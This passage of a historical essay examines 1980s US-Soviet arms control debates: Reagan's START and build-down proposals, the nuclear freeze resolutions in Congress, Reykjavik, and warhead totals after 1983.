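Only the Soviet Union would have had to cut ICBM warheads to meet the limit in the first row, even though the row looks even-handed. Its 308 SS-18s carried 3,080 warheads, so it could not have kept that force intact even if it had scrapped all its other ICBMs. It could have made up part of the loss by adding about 600 warheads to its submarines, where it was weaker.

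The United States could have met the same limit and still deployed the MX. It had 2,152 ICBM warheads. Retiring its 450 single-warhead Minuteman IIs, 52 old Titans and 50 of its Minuteman IIIs would have left 1,500, and 100 MX missiles would have brought the total to exactly 2,500. It could also have gone ahead with Trident II and, because the proposal left out bombers and cruise missiles, with the B-1 and Stealth bombers and cruise missiles.

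The limit of 850 missiles had drawbacks for the Americans. With 600 ICBMs, they would have had room for only 250 submarine missiles, less than half their existing number, on perhaps ten submarines. Critics worried that Soviet forces could hunt so few boats more easily. Even so, START would have disturbed Soviet plans much more than American ones. Wrenn reported the critics' argument that Moscow was supposed to "trade the present for the future" by scrapping existing missiles to limit a buildup that had barely started, while the limits would have affected mostly American weapons already due to retire.

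Officials answered that ICBMs were the weapons best suited to a first strike, so the side with more of them should cut more. The principle is fair, but they applied it selectively, because the MX and Trident II were also designed to destroy silos and START allowed both. More candidly, they also said that Moscow could look after its own interests in the talks, and that a one-sided opening bid would show Reagan was not desperate for an agreement.

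The cuts Reagan proposed in May also would not have closed the window of vulnerability, the danger he had cited in March against a freeze. Wrenn put the existing ratio at about four Soviet warheads for each American silo. With 2,500 Soviet ICBM warheads and the 600 American silos in the example above, the ratio would still have been about four. It would have risen to about six with 400 silos and about twelve with 200. The administration conceded this and said it would solve the problem by finding a safer way to base its missiles.

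### Equal in what?

Brezhnev called the American terms "absolutely unilateral." In August 1982 his negotiators proposed their own limit of 1,800 missiles and bombers on each side, a fifth below the SALT II limit. By Wrenn's figures, the proposal would have cut the Soviet force by about 26 percent and the American force by about 7 percent.

The Soviet Union was therefore offering to cut more launchers, but it could have put more warheads on the missiles it kept. In a paper that Reagan's national security adviser sent him in September 1983, *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Clark)*, officials calculated that the detailed Soviet terms would allow more than 11,000 Soviet missile warheads, compared with about 7,900 then deployed. Each government had proposed equality in the unit that suited it. Reducing first doesn't remove the argument about who is ahead,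 because negotiators must settle it before the first missile is scrapped, whereas a freeze lets both sides stop without settling it.

Reagan softened his terms on 8 June 1983, crediting the Scowcroft commission and Congress in *Remarks Announcing Changes in the United States Position* (1983). He merged the two phases and relaxed the 850-missile limit to make room for the single-warhead ICBMs the commission wanted. He also offered to limit each side to 400 heavy bombers with at most 20 cruise missiles apiece. That allowed each side 8,000 air-launched cruise missiles, more than twice what the United States planned to build, and Soviet negotiators complained.

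### Building while talking

Negotiating reductions first places no limit on either side until both sign an agreement. Defenders saw this as a strength because American programs would keep up the pressure on the Soviet Union. Critics thought the talks would drag on while both arsenals grew, and Cavaiola and Dombey forecast that each side would add thousands of warheads by 1990.

The administration did not rely on reductions first alone. Reagan had called SALT II fatally flawed, but at the end of May 1982 he promised not to undercut existing agreements if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. The Joint Chiefs wanted this because, Time reported, they feared that if both sides stopped observing SALT II, the Soviet Union could add ICBMs faster than the United States could respond. The administration kept to the treaty's terms until the end of 1986, according to the Office of the Historian's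 *Preface* to its START documents. So while Reagan argued that a halt would favor Moscow, the military was relying on a ceiling to keep Moscow from pulling further ahead. That ceiling was much looser than a freeze, since it allowed new models and more warheads.

The talks ran from June 1982 until late 1983 and resumed in March 1985. According to PNND, a network of legislators who work for nuclear disarmament, the START treaty of July 1991 limited ballistic missile warheads to 4,900, almost the number Reagan had proposed nine years earlier.

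### Build-down

Build-down was an attempt to get cuts without waiting for a complete START treaty. On 29 April 1983, Senators William Cohen (R-Maine), Sam Nunn (D-Georgia) and Charles Percy (R-Illinois) wrote to Reagan about the Scowcroft report. Their letter, which the Office of the Historian quotes, proposed a "guaranteed mutual build-down" in which each country would eliminate two nuclear warheads for every one it newly deployed. The senators also asked Reagan to bring START into line with the report and to begin work immediately on a small single-warhead ICBM.

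Alton Frye of the Council on Foreign Relations argued for a build-down at the Federation of American Scientists' hearing on the freeze. He said a comprehensive freeze would take a long time to negotiate and the dangerous new weapons would arrive in the meantime, whereas a simple rule could start reducing both forces immediately. He also expected planners with fewer weapons to take more care that those weapons could survive an attack, which would make the smaller forces safer.

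Reagan welcomed the senators' letter. In his reply of 12 May (Reagan Library, 1983), he described the American goal as cutting force levels "while permitting modernization of U.S. forces." On 4 October he announced that his negotiators would take a build-down proposal to Geneva.

The instructions he gave them that day are in the White House's *U.S. Approach to START Negotiations* (1983), a directive that the government has since declassified. They were more complicated than two for one:

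- **New warheads on MIRVed ICBMs:** retire two existing warheads for each.
- **New warheads on submarine missiles:** retire three existing warheads for every two.
- **Minimum cut:** about 5 percent a year, whether or not a country deploys anything new, until each side is down to 5,000 ballistic missile warheads.
- **Which rule applies:** whichever produces the larger reduction in a given year.
- **Bombers:** a parallel build-down, counting aircraft and not the weapons aboard them.

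The annual cut was a firm proposal, but the ratios were only a basis for discussion until officials worked out definitions and verification rules. Many accounts add a one-for-one rule for new single-warhead ICBMs. The directive has no ratio for them, though such a rule would fit the scheme's aim of requiring fewer warheads to be retired when safer weapons were deployed.

### What the ratios would have required

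If the United States deployed 100 new missiles with ten warheads each, it would add 1,000 warheads and have to retire 2,000. Its total would fall by 1,000.

| New deployment | Warheads added | Old warheads retired | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MX missiles (two for one) | 1,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 |
| 1,000 warheads on submarine missiles (three for two) | 1,000 | 1,500 | −500 |

Giving up 2,000 warheads would have meant less than it sounds. Officials meant to use the SALT counting rules, under which each Poseidon submarine missile would count as 14 warheads, the maximum it had carried in a test, although most carried nine or ten. These rules put each side at about 8,800 warheads, when the Americans had deployed 7,300 and the Soviets 7,900. Clark's paper anticipated the charge that Washington was offering to give up 1,500 warheads that did not exist, and its main reply was that satellites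 could check only the maximum.

A Poseidon submarine had 16 missiles, each counted as 14 warheads, so retiring one submarine would have counted as 224. Retiring nine would have offset the entire MX force. In any year without new deployments, retiring two would have met the 5 percent minimum of about 440 warheads. These submarines dated from the 1960s and did not have many years of service left.

The ratios would seldom have applied, because the 5 percent rule would usually have required a larger cut. Suppose the United States deployed an unusually large number of new weapons in one year, with 33 MX missiles and a new Trident submarine carrying 192 warheads. The ratios would require a net cut of 330 warheads for the MX and 96 for the submarine, or 426 in all, while the 5 percent rule would require 440. The ratios, which were meant to steer both countries toward safer weapons, would therefore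 have had little effect.

The White House had wanted only the percentage cut. Howe told the secretary of state in *Information Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State* that most officials opposed linking cuts to modernization, because nobody could easily define a "new" weapon or verify one. Another problem, raised in Clark's paper, was that a country with newer weapons could put off replacing them and cut nothing. Under a bare two-for-one rule, the United States would have deployed the MX and lost 1,000 warheads while the Soviet Union kept its whole force. Requiring cuts in exchange for new weapons most disadvantages the country that needs them first, which in 1983 was the United States.

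### How well did build-down answer the lock-in charge?

Build-down with the minimum cut added answered the timing claim better than any other design. Both sides could have replaced old weapons, so the date of the agreement would have mattered much less than the date of a freeze. It also answered the claim of a Soviet lead, at least in missile warheads, by bringing both sides to 5,000. It did not settle throw-weight, because the directive called for a parallel reduction in destructive capacity but gave no figure. A Soviet force with the same number of warheads on bigger missiles could have carried larger warheads, or added more if the treaty collapsed.

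The build-down did less to address the argument about Soviet incentives. Reagan's officials had said that Soviet leaders would accept cuts to avoid the new American weapons, but under a build-down they would have accepted the cuts and still faced the weapons. The Federation of American Scientists had already made this complaint about the MX, calling it "a non-negotiable bargaining chip."

A more serious objection is that build-down could have favored the weapons most suited to a first strike. In the MX example, the United States would have retired about 143 Poseidon missiles. Roughly half its missile submarines were at sea in peacetime, so about 70 of those missiles, with about 700 warheads, would have survived a surprise attack. Their warheads were too small and inaccurate to threaten silos. The 100 MX missiles replacing them would have carried enough accurate warheads to aim two at each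 of 500 Soviet silos, but few of the missiles were likely to survive a Soviet strike. The American warhead total would have fallen by 1,000, but both governments would have had more reason to fire first in a crisis.

American planners could have retired Minuteman missiles instead of making that trade, and the new Trident submarines would have replaced some of the lost sea-based force. The freeze movement's main complaint was that the rule left this choice to the planners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Arms Control Scams and Legislating Arms Control* (1983) called build-down "progress through procurement" and predicted that weapons designers, left to themselves, would buy the most dangerous weapons.

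Christopher Paine told Frye at the hearing that the rule would be "an enormous loophole." He estimated that 75 to 80 percent of the arms race was now in capability and perhaps 20 percent in numbers. He thought scrapping obsolete warheads would do little good and some harm, because it would make new ones politically easier to build. William Arkin, another critic of American nuclear policy on the panel, added that without a ban on production a country could reuse the nuclear components of its retired warheads in new weapons.

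Frye expected smaller forces to be safer, which is plausible for forces much smaller than 5,000 missile warheads a side. At that level, planners would have had room for both survivable weapons and weapons that could destroy silos, and the American plan included both. The three-for-two ratio also favored Trident II, which could survive at sea but would threaten silos.

### The freeze movement's alternatives

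Freeze supporters had their own plans for dealing with unequal forces. Paine's draft treaty combined the freeze with immediate reductions of 7.5 percent a year from the SALT II limits. In Europe, the Soviet Union would remove launchers for 572 warheads over two years, at 24 a month, the same number as the American missiles NATO would have given up under the freeze. This would have cut the Soviet medium-range force roughly in half, but still left Moscow with about 650 such warheads and the Americans with none. When William Hyland asked whether the cuts were mandatory, Paine weakened this answer to the lock-in charge by calling them desirable and saying the freeze could stand without them.

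Jeremy Stone of the Federation proposed a narrower "Ballistic Missile Holiday" to a Senate subcommittee on which Cohen and Nunn sat. Under it, neither side would build new types of ICBM or submarine missile. Brezhnev had offered in 1981 to ban new submarine missiles, and Stone thought the United States should accept before both sides could destroy silos from the sea. His plan would have stopped the counterforce weapons that build-down allowed, but not the B-1 and Stealth bombers. It would not have satisfied those who thought the Soviet Union already had a usable lead in ICBMs.

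### Why build-down went nowhere

In the spring of 1983, supporters in the House tried to substitute build-down for the freeze resolution and lost 190 to 229. The White House was more receptive, in good part because of the MX. Clark advised Reagan in a paper that the American position in START was sound and needed no fundamental change, but that some form of build-down "must be forthcoming" to secure votes for defense programs. Howe reported that the staff wanted to give the impression of putting the idea into effect immediately while confining it to a working group in Geneva. He also described a discussion of how to get six members of Congress who favored build-down to commit to the MX.

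The build-down therefore added little to the American offer except a timetable. That doesn't make the proposal insincere, since the percentage cut would have led to the 5,000 warheads Reagan had wanted from the start.

Officials expected Moscow to object, reasonably, that the plan left out bomber weapons. The United States had more than twice as many heavy bombers as the Soviet Union and planned to build 3,000 to 4,000 air-launched cruise missiles. Equal limits of 5,000 missile warheads would have left the United States well ahead once bomber weapons were counted. In his directive, Reagan told the negotiators to explore lower cruise missile limits and seek trades between American and Soviet strengths, but he ruled out treating the weapons on slow bombers like missile warheads.

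When Reagan announced the build-down plan, he complained that Washington had always had to "push, pull, probe, and prod" to get any movement, according to the Reagan Library (1983). The Soviet delegation rejected it. In November the first new American missiles reached Europe, and the Soviet Union soon let the START talks lapse. When the two governments resumed negotiations in 1985, they discussed halving their arsenals and did not return to build-down.

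### A freeze with a right to match

Cutting both arsenals by half can also be charged with locking in a disadvantage. At Reykjavik on 11 October 1986, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gorbachev proposed that both sides cut every type of strategic weapon by 50 percent, which he said would lower the level of confrontation and keep the structure of each force. Reagan objected that the Soviet Union outnumbered the United States, and "If we cut by 50%, they would still have more than we do." If one side has 1,400 missiles and the other has 1,000, halving leaves 700 and 500, so the lead falls from 400 missiles to 200 but the ratio stays the same.

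In the same record, Reagan asked for a ceiling on one class of weapon at the current Soviet level, with an American right to match it. This formula directly addresses the lock-in charge. In the earlier example, the country with 1,400 missiles would have to stop, and the country with 1,000 could build up to 1,400. If the second country chose not to, it would stay behind by its own decision, not because a treaty forbade it to catch up.

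Sources differ on which weapons he meant. An online archive's summary of a British Foreign Office file, *Pages 162-163 from FCO 82-1724*, describes a freeze on "strategic nuclear forces," with an American right to build up to Soviet levels if later talks failed to produce reductions. The American record shows that he meant shorter-range intermediate missiles, which Gorbachev described as having a range of up to 1,000 kilometers. The Soviet Union had such missiles, including the SS-23, and the United States had none of its own in service. A simple freeze on them would have favored the Soviet Union, as with the SS-20s in 1982.

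It is less clear whether Gorbachev accepted the right to match. The next morning he offered to eliminate longer-range missiles from Europe, keep 100 warheads in Asia, and freeze the shorter-range missiles while the two sides negotiated over them. Reagan agreed. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records an American right to match the 100 warheads, but only on US territory, and does not record either leader repeating that right for the shorter-range missiles. In Parliament on 29 October, according to Hansard (1986), a member asked about a matching NATO force. The minister answered that the alliance had always sought a right to equal global ceilings, and that the details of the freeze had not been worked out.

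A right to match helps the weaker side only if that side can use it. The United States would have needed a suitable missile and an allied government willing to take it, three years after the fight over the Pershing II. If the weaker side had used the right, the freeze would have led to a buildup. But the threat of a buildup might also have given Moscow a reason to negotiate the number down, which an unconditional freeze would not have done.

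The Reykjavik meeting ended in a dispute over missile defense, and nothing agreed there took effect. In 1987 the INF Treaty banned the shorter-range missiles along with the longer-range ones, so neither side had any left for the other to match.

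## What happened to the freeze resolutions in Congress?

In 1982 and 1983 members of Congress voted on two opposite policies that supporters called a freeze. Senators Kennedy and Hatfield wanted to halt the arms race and then make cuts. Senators Jackson and Warner, with Reagan's support, wanted to cut to equal levels and then halt. The House narrowly voted to cut first in August 1982. In May 1983 it voted to halt first, but only after adding so many conditions that both sides claimed to have won. The Senate set the Kennedy-Hatfield proposal aside that October.

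### Two plans with one name

The Federation of American Scientists, which supported Kennedy and Hatfield, compared the two texts in April 1982.

| | Kennedy and Hatfield | Jackson and Warner |
|---|---|---|
| First step | "decide when and how to achieve a mutual and verifiable freeze" | Cut to "equal and sharply reduced levels of forces" |
| Second step | Major reductions, by annual percentages or similar means | Freeze at the new levels |
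| What the freeze would cover | Testing, production and further deployment of nuclear weapons, missiles and delivery systems | Nuclear forces, with no further definition |
| The existing balance | Sponsors thought it roughly equal | An "imbalance" that made nuclear war more likely |

Under either plan, both countries would eventually have had to stop adding weapons, so all four senators could fairly call their proposals a freeze. But the Jackson-Warner plan, unlike the other, would have let the United States build the MX and send missiles to Europe for as long as the talks on cuts lasted.

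In her Call, Forsberg had asked for a halt, but Kennedy and Hatfield's resolution only asked the two governments to decide when and how to have one. Maar cites the historian David Cortright's judgment that the legislation fell far short of what local activists expected from the outset. Opponents later weakened the freeze a good deal more.

The White House helped draft the Jackson-Warner resolution, according to Time, and by early April it had 61 sponsors in the Senate and 103 in the House. Kennedy and Hatfield had about 20 senators on their side, and the Federation counted 122 supporters in the House. If no senator signed both resolutions, about 81 of the 100 could tell voters they supported a freeze.

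Some members signed neither and asked instead for arms talks to begin at once. One was Clement Zablocki, a Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee. By June he had become the chief sponsor of the House freeze resolution.

### The votes of 1982

On 9 June the Senate Foreign Relations Committee passed over both resolutions and approved a text of its own, 12 to 5. Lowenthal and Freedman note that this text did not mention a freeze. The committee praised Reagan's START proposal, asked for sharp cuts to equal levels, and urged the government not to undercut the SALT agreements. The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal* (1982) called the vote a victory for Reagan. In September a Judiciary subcommittee found that even this mild text went beyond the constitutional powers of Congress. By December the full Senate had not voted on it.

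The House committee, by contrast, voted on 23 June to ask the negotiators to agree on a freeze and then on reductions, and to call for prompt US approval of SALT II if the United States could verify the treaty adequately. The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze* gives the vote as 26 to 9, with seven Republicans in favor, while a brief by Lowenthal and Freedman gives it three times as 28 to 8. The second count is probably the official one, because the brief also lists the committee's printed report, whereas the newspaper was reporting just after the vote.

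When the full House debated the resolution on 5 August, William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, offered a substitute that kept the word "freeze" but put reductions first. He proposed an agreement to freeze strategic forces at equal and substantially reduced levels, according to *97th Congress > House > Vote 590* in Voteview, a database of congressional votes. He dropped the call to approve SALT II and reaffirmed an existing law against accepting an arms agreement that left the United States with lower force levels than the Soviet Union. Benjamin Gilman, a New York Republican, had added a statement that the consequences of a continued arms race were unacceptable, which made the substitute easier for worried members to support.

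Broomfield's substitute won, 204 to 202. If one of its supporters had switched, it would have failed on a tie. The House then refused, 229 to 175, to send the resolution back to committee, and passed it 273 to 125, so at least 69 members who voted for the final text had not voted for the substitute. Many of them had presumably wanted an immediate freeze and settled for a resolution that at least favored arms control.

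The same day, Reagan praised the result as a signal to Moscow and strong support for his negotiators (Reagan Library, 1982). The Soviet news agency TASS said the administration had won by "raw political bargaining, undisguised scare tactics and blackmail."

Besides the lock-in charge, officials had argued that a freeze resolution would hamper the negotiators. They said it would merge the talks on strategic and European missiles, complicating both, and show Soviet leaders what Congress was likely to accept. The second point had some merit, since Soviet negotiators could hold out for a freeze if they knew the House wanted one. But almost any public debate about a negotiation gives the other side similar information, and Congress would eventually have to approve a treaty.

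### The White House campaign

Reagan's aides had begun organizing against the freeze in the spring of 1982. Maar quotes an April memo in which William Clark, the national security adviser, said the issue "may be the most important national security opportunity and challenge" of the administration. Another aide, Red Cavaney, thought neutralizing the movement completely would be "exceedingly difficult." He advised colleagues not to mock people whose support for a freeze might come from moral conviction, and to answer them through the press and friendly research institutes. By the end of May, David Gergen and Robert McFarlane were chairing a White House group to coordinate the effort.

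The aides also worked in the states that were voting on a freeze that autumn. Elizabeth Dole, who ran the White House office that dealt with outside groups, set up a "Wisconsin Anti Freeze Effort." Officials called and wrote to the governor, sent prominent speakers and placed newspaper articles. They worked with a local anti-freeze coalition in every state with a referendum, but eight of the nine states that Maar counts passed the freeze measure.

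Catholics particularly worried the administration because many had left the Democrats to vote for Reagan in 1980, and their bishops were drafting a letter on nuclear weapons. Reagan defended his policy to a Catholic audience in Connecticut in August 1982. That December, an unsigned memo circulating in the administration proposed shifting attention to abortion, on which the bishops and Reagan agreed. The administration also pressed the bishops to call for a "curb" on the arms race instead of a "halt." They chose "halt" and approved the letter by 238 to 9 on 3 May 1983, the day before the final House vote on the freeze (NZPA-Reuter, *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*).

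Maar argues that Reagan's missile defense program did the freeze movement the most damage. Reagan announced the program on 23 March 1983, during the House's freeze debate. The physicist Edward Teller had written to him in July 1982 that such technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to freeze supporters. The letter is good evidence that Reagan's allies saw missile defense as a way to counter the movement, but weaker evidence of Reagan's own motives. The House still passed a freeze resolution six weeks after the announcement.

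### What the polls asked

The polls help explain why Reagan's aides wanted to use the word "freeze" themselves. In March 1982 a Newsweek poll found that 60 percent favored a freeze, although 43 percent hadn't heard of the freeze campaign. Many people were probably judging the idea from the interviewer's description.

The New York Times/CBS News poll that year is more useful because it described a freeze in two ways. Support fell from 72 to 30 percent when respondents were asked about a freeze that might leave the Soviet Union somewhat stronger. That condition was essentially Reagan's lock-in charge, so the result shows how much the charge would matter to people who believed it, but not how many did. Freeze supporters, who held that the two arsenals were equal, could say that the public wanted their proposal, while Reagan could say that most people would reject a freeze if they knew the facts.

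It also shows the political appeal of the Jackson-Warner resolution, which offered the popular word without the unpopular condition.

Some surveys did not try to measure opinion. In March 1982 the evangelist Jerry Falwell, a Reagan ally, bought full-page newspaper advertisements with a three-question "ballot" on the arms race and whether to trust the Soviets. One reader complained to the Los Angeles Times that Falwell had slanted every question. A Gallup poll found that evangelicals, whom Falwell claimed to speak for, favored a freeze by more than three to one.

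California's vote in November 1982 was a harder test of the arguments. Voters had seen television advertisements in which the actor Charlton Heston said that the Soviets would not honor a freeze and that it would weaken American deterrence. The measure won with 52 percent, well below the support in national polls, though California's voters are not a national sample and the two sides' advertising may not be the only reason for the gap.

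### The 1983 resolution, clause by clause

Democrats gained 26 House seats in November 1982, and Zablocki tried again in the new Congress with House Joint Resolution 13. In Lowenthal and Freedman's outline of the text he introduced, the negotiators were to:

- freeze all testing, production and deployment of nuclear warheads, missiles and other delivery systems
- make substantial and equitable reductions, through numerical ceilings, annual percentages or other means
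- merge START with the talks on missiles in Europe

The committee approved the resolution 27 to 9 in March 1983, with four Republicans and all but one of its Democrats in favor. In *Old resolutions never die, they just get amended*, Time predicted that the House would pass it within the week. The House did not pass it until 4 May, after 42 hours of debate on six days, according to Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution*.

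Opponents first tried to make the freeze optional or remove its substance. In March, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*, the House voted 215 to 209 against letting negotiators choose between a freeze and reductions. It also voted 226 to 195 against a proposal by Samuel Stratton, a New York Democrat, to exempt the MX and B-1. The attempt to replace the freeze with build-down also failed. On 21 April, 214 members backed a motion by Zablocki to end debate on most amendments.

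The opponents did better with amendments that left the freeze in the text but limited its effect. The summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* contains more than a dozen provisos. These mattered most:

| Proviso in the final text | Effect |
|---|---|
| Until both countries ratify an agreement, the United States may modernize and deploy its weapons | Members could vote for the freeze and for the MX |
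| Without an agreement, the United States may carry out NATO's 1979 decision | The missiles could go to Europe that autumn |
| Submarines do not count as delivery systems | Work on Trident submarines could go on, but not on new missiles for them |
| Either side may replace a weapon with another of the same type | Little, because Forsberg's freeze allowed this |
| The United States may improve the safety of its bombers | Some modernization could continue under the name of safety |
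| Committees will study build-down | The main rival plan stayed alive |
| Reductions must follow within a set time | The freeze could end |

The permissions to keep building changed less than they seemed to, because the sponsors had always asked for a negotiated agreement, and neither country would have had to stop anything until both governments signed one. But without those permissions, supporters could have argued that a member who had voted for a freeze should not vote to fund weapons the freeze would ban.

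The one large change to the freeze itself was a time limit proposed by Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat, which the House adopted by 221 to 203 just before the final vote. It called for reductions "within a reasonable, specified period of time" that the negotiators would choose. That wording leaves open what would happen if the two sides missed the deadline, but NZPA-Reuter reported that both supporters and opponents took it to mean the freeze would end.

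Levitas's amendment partly answered Reagan's complaint that a freeze would leave Moscow with no reason to accept cuts, because Soviet leaders would have had to agree to reductions if they wanted the freeze to last. But either government could have escaped the freeze by stalling the talks on cuts. Reagan wanted the MX and Trident II, so an administration like his would have had as much reason to stall as Moscow.

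### What the vote could do

The House passed the amended resolution 278 to 149. Members had argued for much of the debate about whether it would bind the president. Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican, mocked the idea of a partly binding resolution as "a carnivorous vegetarian." In the end both sides treated it as non-binding and largely symbolic.

The resolution could not have become law without the Senate and the president. Reagan would almost certainly have vetoed it, according to NZPA-Reuter, and its 278 votes in the House were seven short of the two-thirds of those voting needed to override a veto. Even as law, it could hardly have made him sign a treaty he opposed, and one proviso preserved his power to make treaties.

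The resolution could still put pressure on Reagan. Paul Simon, an Illinois Democrat, called it "basically a message to the president." A majority of the House had now rejected Reagan's claim that an immediate freeze would be dangerous, and his negotiators and the Soviet government both knew it. Congress could have put more pressure on him by withholding money, but on 24 May the House voted 239 to 186 to release funds for the MX missile. Reagan thanked members of both parties for supporting the Scowcroft commission's recommendations (Reagan Library (1983)). The House had 435 members, so at least 82 must have voted for both the freeze and the missile. Maar takes this as proof that their support for a freeze was mostly rhetorical. Those members could answer that the resolution explicitly allowed the MX until there was a treaty.

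The Republican leader in the House, Robert Michel, said that "the pure 'freeze' has lost." The sponsors said they had kept the central principle, that a freeze would come before reductions. Both were partly right, since opponents had limited the resolution's practical effect and given the freeze an expiry date, but the sponsors had kept the order that the House had reversed in 1982.

Reagan welcomed the Levitas amendment by name but called the rest of the resolution ambiguous and inconsistent, according to the Reagan Library (1983). He objected that members wanted both a freeze and a stable balance, when a freeze would prevent a balance. Those goals conflict only if the Soviet Union was ahead, which the sponsors denied. The resolution did contain a different inconsistency, because it was about maintaining equal forces, yet members had added a research program to assure the superiority of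 the American deterrent.

### The Senate in October

Kennedy brought the freeze to the Senate floor on 31 October 1983 as an amendment to a bill raising the federal debt limit. He said a freeze would save $100 billion over five years. Robert Dole, the Kansas Republican managing the bill, answered that the amendment had nothing to do with the debt limit, which would expire at midnight.

Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, argued at length that a freeze would mean "locking in forever the strategic superiority of the Soviets" (Congressional Record, 1983). But he gave the Soviet Union a lead of only about 4 percent in ballistic missile warheads, 7,500 to 7,200, and his list of Soviet advantages left out bomber weapons, in which the United States was well ahead.

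Helms also said that 77 percent of American warheads were at least 15 years old, while 95 percent of Soviet warheads were on launchers less than ten years old. But most American missile warheads were on the Minuteman III and Poseidon, which had entered service in 1970 and 1971. His American figure makes sense only if he was counting the age of the silos, submarines and bombers. By that measure, many of the Soviet SS-18s would have counted as older too, because they sat in converted SS-9 silos.

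He then listed seven earlier "freezes" that he said the Soviets had violated or ignored. Four were unilateral American decisions that Moscow had never agreed to match, such as Carter's cancellation of the B-1. Those four were fair evidence that the Soviet Union would not stop building just because the United States did, but poor evidence of how it would act under a freeze both sides had signed.

Dole moved to table the amendment, which would kill it without a direct vote, and the motion passed 58 to 40 (Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*). Some senators may have voted with him only to get the debt bill passed. Kennedy's side still got twice as many votes as his resolution had sponsors in the spring of 1982.

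## Did events after 1983 prove either side right?

By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had abolished a whole class of missiles and signed a treaty to cut their strategic weapons. This appears to support the prediction by Reagan's officials that Moscow would agree to cuts if the United States built new weapons first. But both arsenals grew by thousands of warheads before they shrank, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who signed for Moscow, was very different from the leaders Reagan's officials had dealt with in 1982.

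Events after 1983 mainly bear on the incentive claim. If that claim was right, a freeze that cancelled the new American weapons would also have prevented the later cuts.

### The walkout and the return

The first new American missiles, cruise missiles for a base in Britain, arrived on 14 November 1983. Two nights earlier the Soviet negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, telephoned his American counterpart, Paul Nitze, and asked to meet the next day. According to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*, he said that if Washington proposed a cut of 572 on each side, Moscow would accept, and would for the moment stop insisting on counting British and French forces. Soviet negotiators had insisted on that for nearly two years, so the approaching deployment had evidently led them to concede the point. But the offer would still have left the Soviet Union with missiles facing Europe and the United States with none. Nitze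 replied that his government would not turn a Soviet proposal into its own.

In October, according to the Reagan Library (1983), the White House promised to keep negotiating after deployment began, and to halt or reverse deployment if the two sides reached a fair agreement. The Soviet negotiators walked out anyway on 23 November, the day after the West German parliament approved the missiles. On 8 December they ended the strategic talks without setting a date to resume.

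For the next few months, events went much as the freeze campaign had feared. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Arms control chronology* (1984), Moscow announced in May 1984 that it had moved more missile submarines to waters off the American coast and would deploy more SS-20s. It also refused to resume talks on missiles in Europe until NATO removed the new American missiles. The Soviet Union had 315 SS-20s in place in June 1982 and 405 when it signed the treaty abolishing them.

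Moscow then dropped its condition for resuming arms control talks. On 22 November 1984, about two weeks after Reagan's re-election, the two governments announced that the talks would resume, and the American missiles stayed where they were. This supports the administration's case. Mikhail Gorbachev's leadership cannot have caused the change, because he did not take office until March 1985.

However, Reagan's missile defense program may explain why the Soviets returned to the talks. Edward Rowny, who led the American side in the strategic talks, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the Soviets would come back only if the talks covered space weapons and the treaty limiting missile defenses. Most Soviet proposals in 1984 had been about space. If the missile defense program brought them back, a freeze might have left that incentive in place, because Forsberg's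 proposal did not cover non-nuclear defenses.

### What each side added

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that closely tracked nuclear weapons, published yearly totals for both sides. The American figures below come from Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1989*, and the Soviet figures come from their later edition, *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996* (1997).

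| Strategic warheads at the end of | United States | Soviet Union | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 10,515 | 8,716 | 1,799 |
| 1987 | 13,173 | 10,620 | 2,553 |
| 1989 | 12,477 | 11,540 | 937 |

These totals are higher than the Congressional Budget Office's, which put both sides near 9,000 in 1983. Norris and Cochran included submarines in overhaul and assumed that bombers carried large bomb loads, so the size of the American lead is uncertain. The later edition adds several hundred American bomber weapons to the totals for 1987 and 1989, but the lead still rises and then falls.

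A freeze at the end of 1982 would have prevented the addition of 2,658 American warheads by 1987 and 2,824 Soviet ones by 1989. About 70 percent of the American increase was in bomber weapons, including most of the roughly 1,600 cruise missiles the Air Force put on B-52s. The net gain in ICBM warheads by 1987 was only 161. For most of the decade, the American buildup was mainly in slow weapons poorly suited to a surprise attack. The weapons Forsberg feared most came late and in small numbers. The Air Force finished deploying 50 MX missiles in December 1988, and Trident II went to sea in 1990.

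The Soviet Union nearly tripled its bomber weapons, from 568 in 1982 to 1,572 in 1989, after it began deploying a version of the Bear bomber that carried cruise missiles. It also deployed the mobile SS-25 and, from December 1987, the ten-warhead SS-24. At the end of 1991, after START I was signed in July, the Soviet strategic total was 10,164 warheads, still well above the 1982 total. It did not fall below the 1982 level until 1994, when the Soviet Union no longer existed. Even a freeze that led to no cuts would therefore have kept the number of Soviet warheads able to reach the United States below its actual level for more than ten years.

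A freeze alone would have left the Soviet Union as the only side with medium-range missiles in Europe. That would have been much worse for NATO than the INF Treaty, under which both sides gave up all their medium-range missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, including shorter-range missiles.

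### Why did Moscow agree to cuts?

Gorbachev has given some of the best evidence for the incentive claim. In a Moscow Times interview for the treaty's 25th anniversary (Lifflander, *Q&A*, 2012), he said Soviet leaders had come to see the SS-20 deployment as a mistake because it let the Americans install Pershing IIs within five minutes' flight of Moscow, which was "like holding a gun to our head." He had reason to stress the danger, since his own officers had accused him of giving away too much. But the National Security Archive also says the Soviet military supported the treaty because it saw these fast missiles as the most threatening.

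NATO's unity probably mattered as well. ADST's *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016), from an oral history project on American diplomacy, credits it with much of the success. The Soviet Union had spent four years trying to stop the deployment by influencing Western opinion, and after November 1983 it could get the missiles removed only by giving something up.

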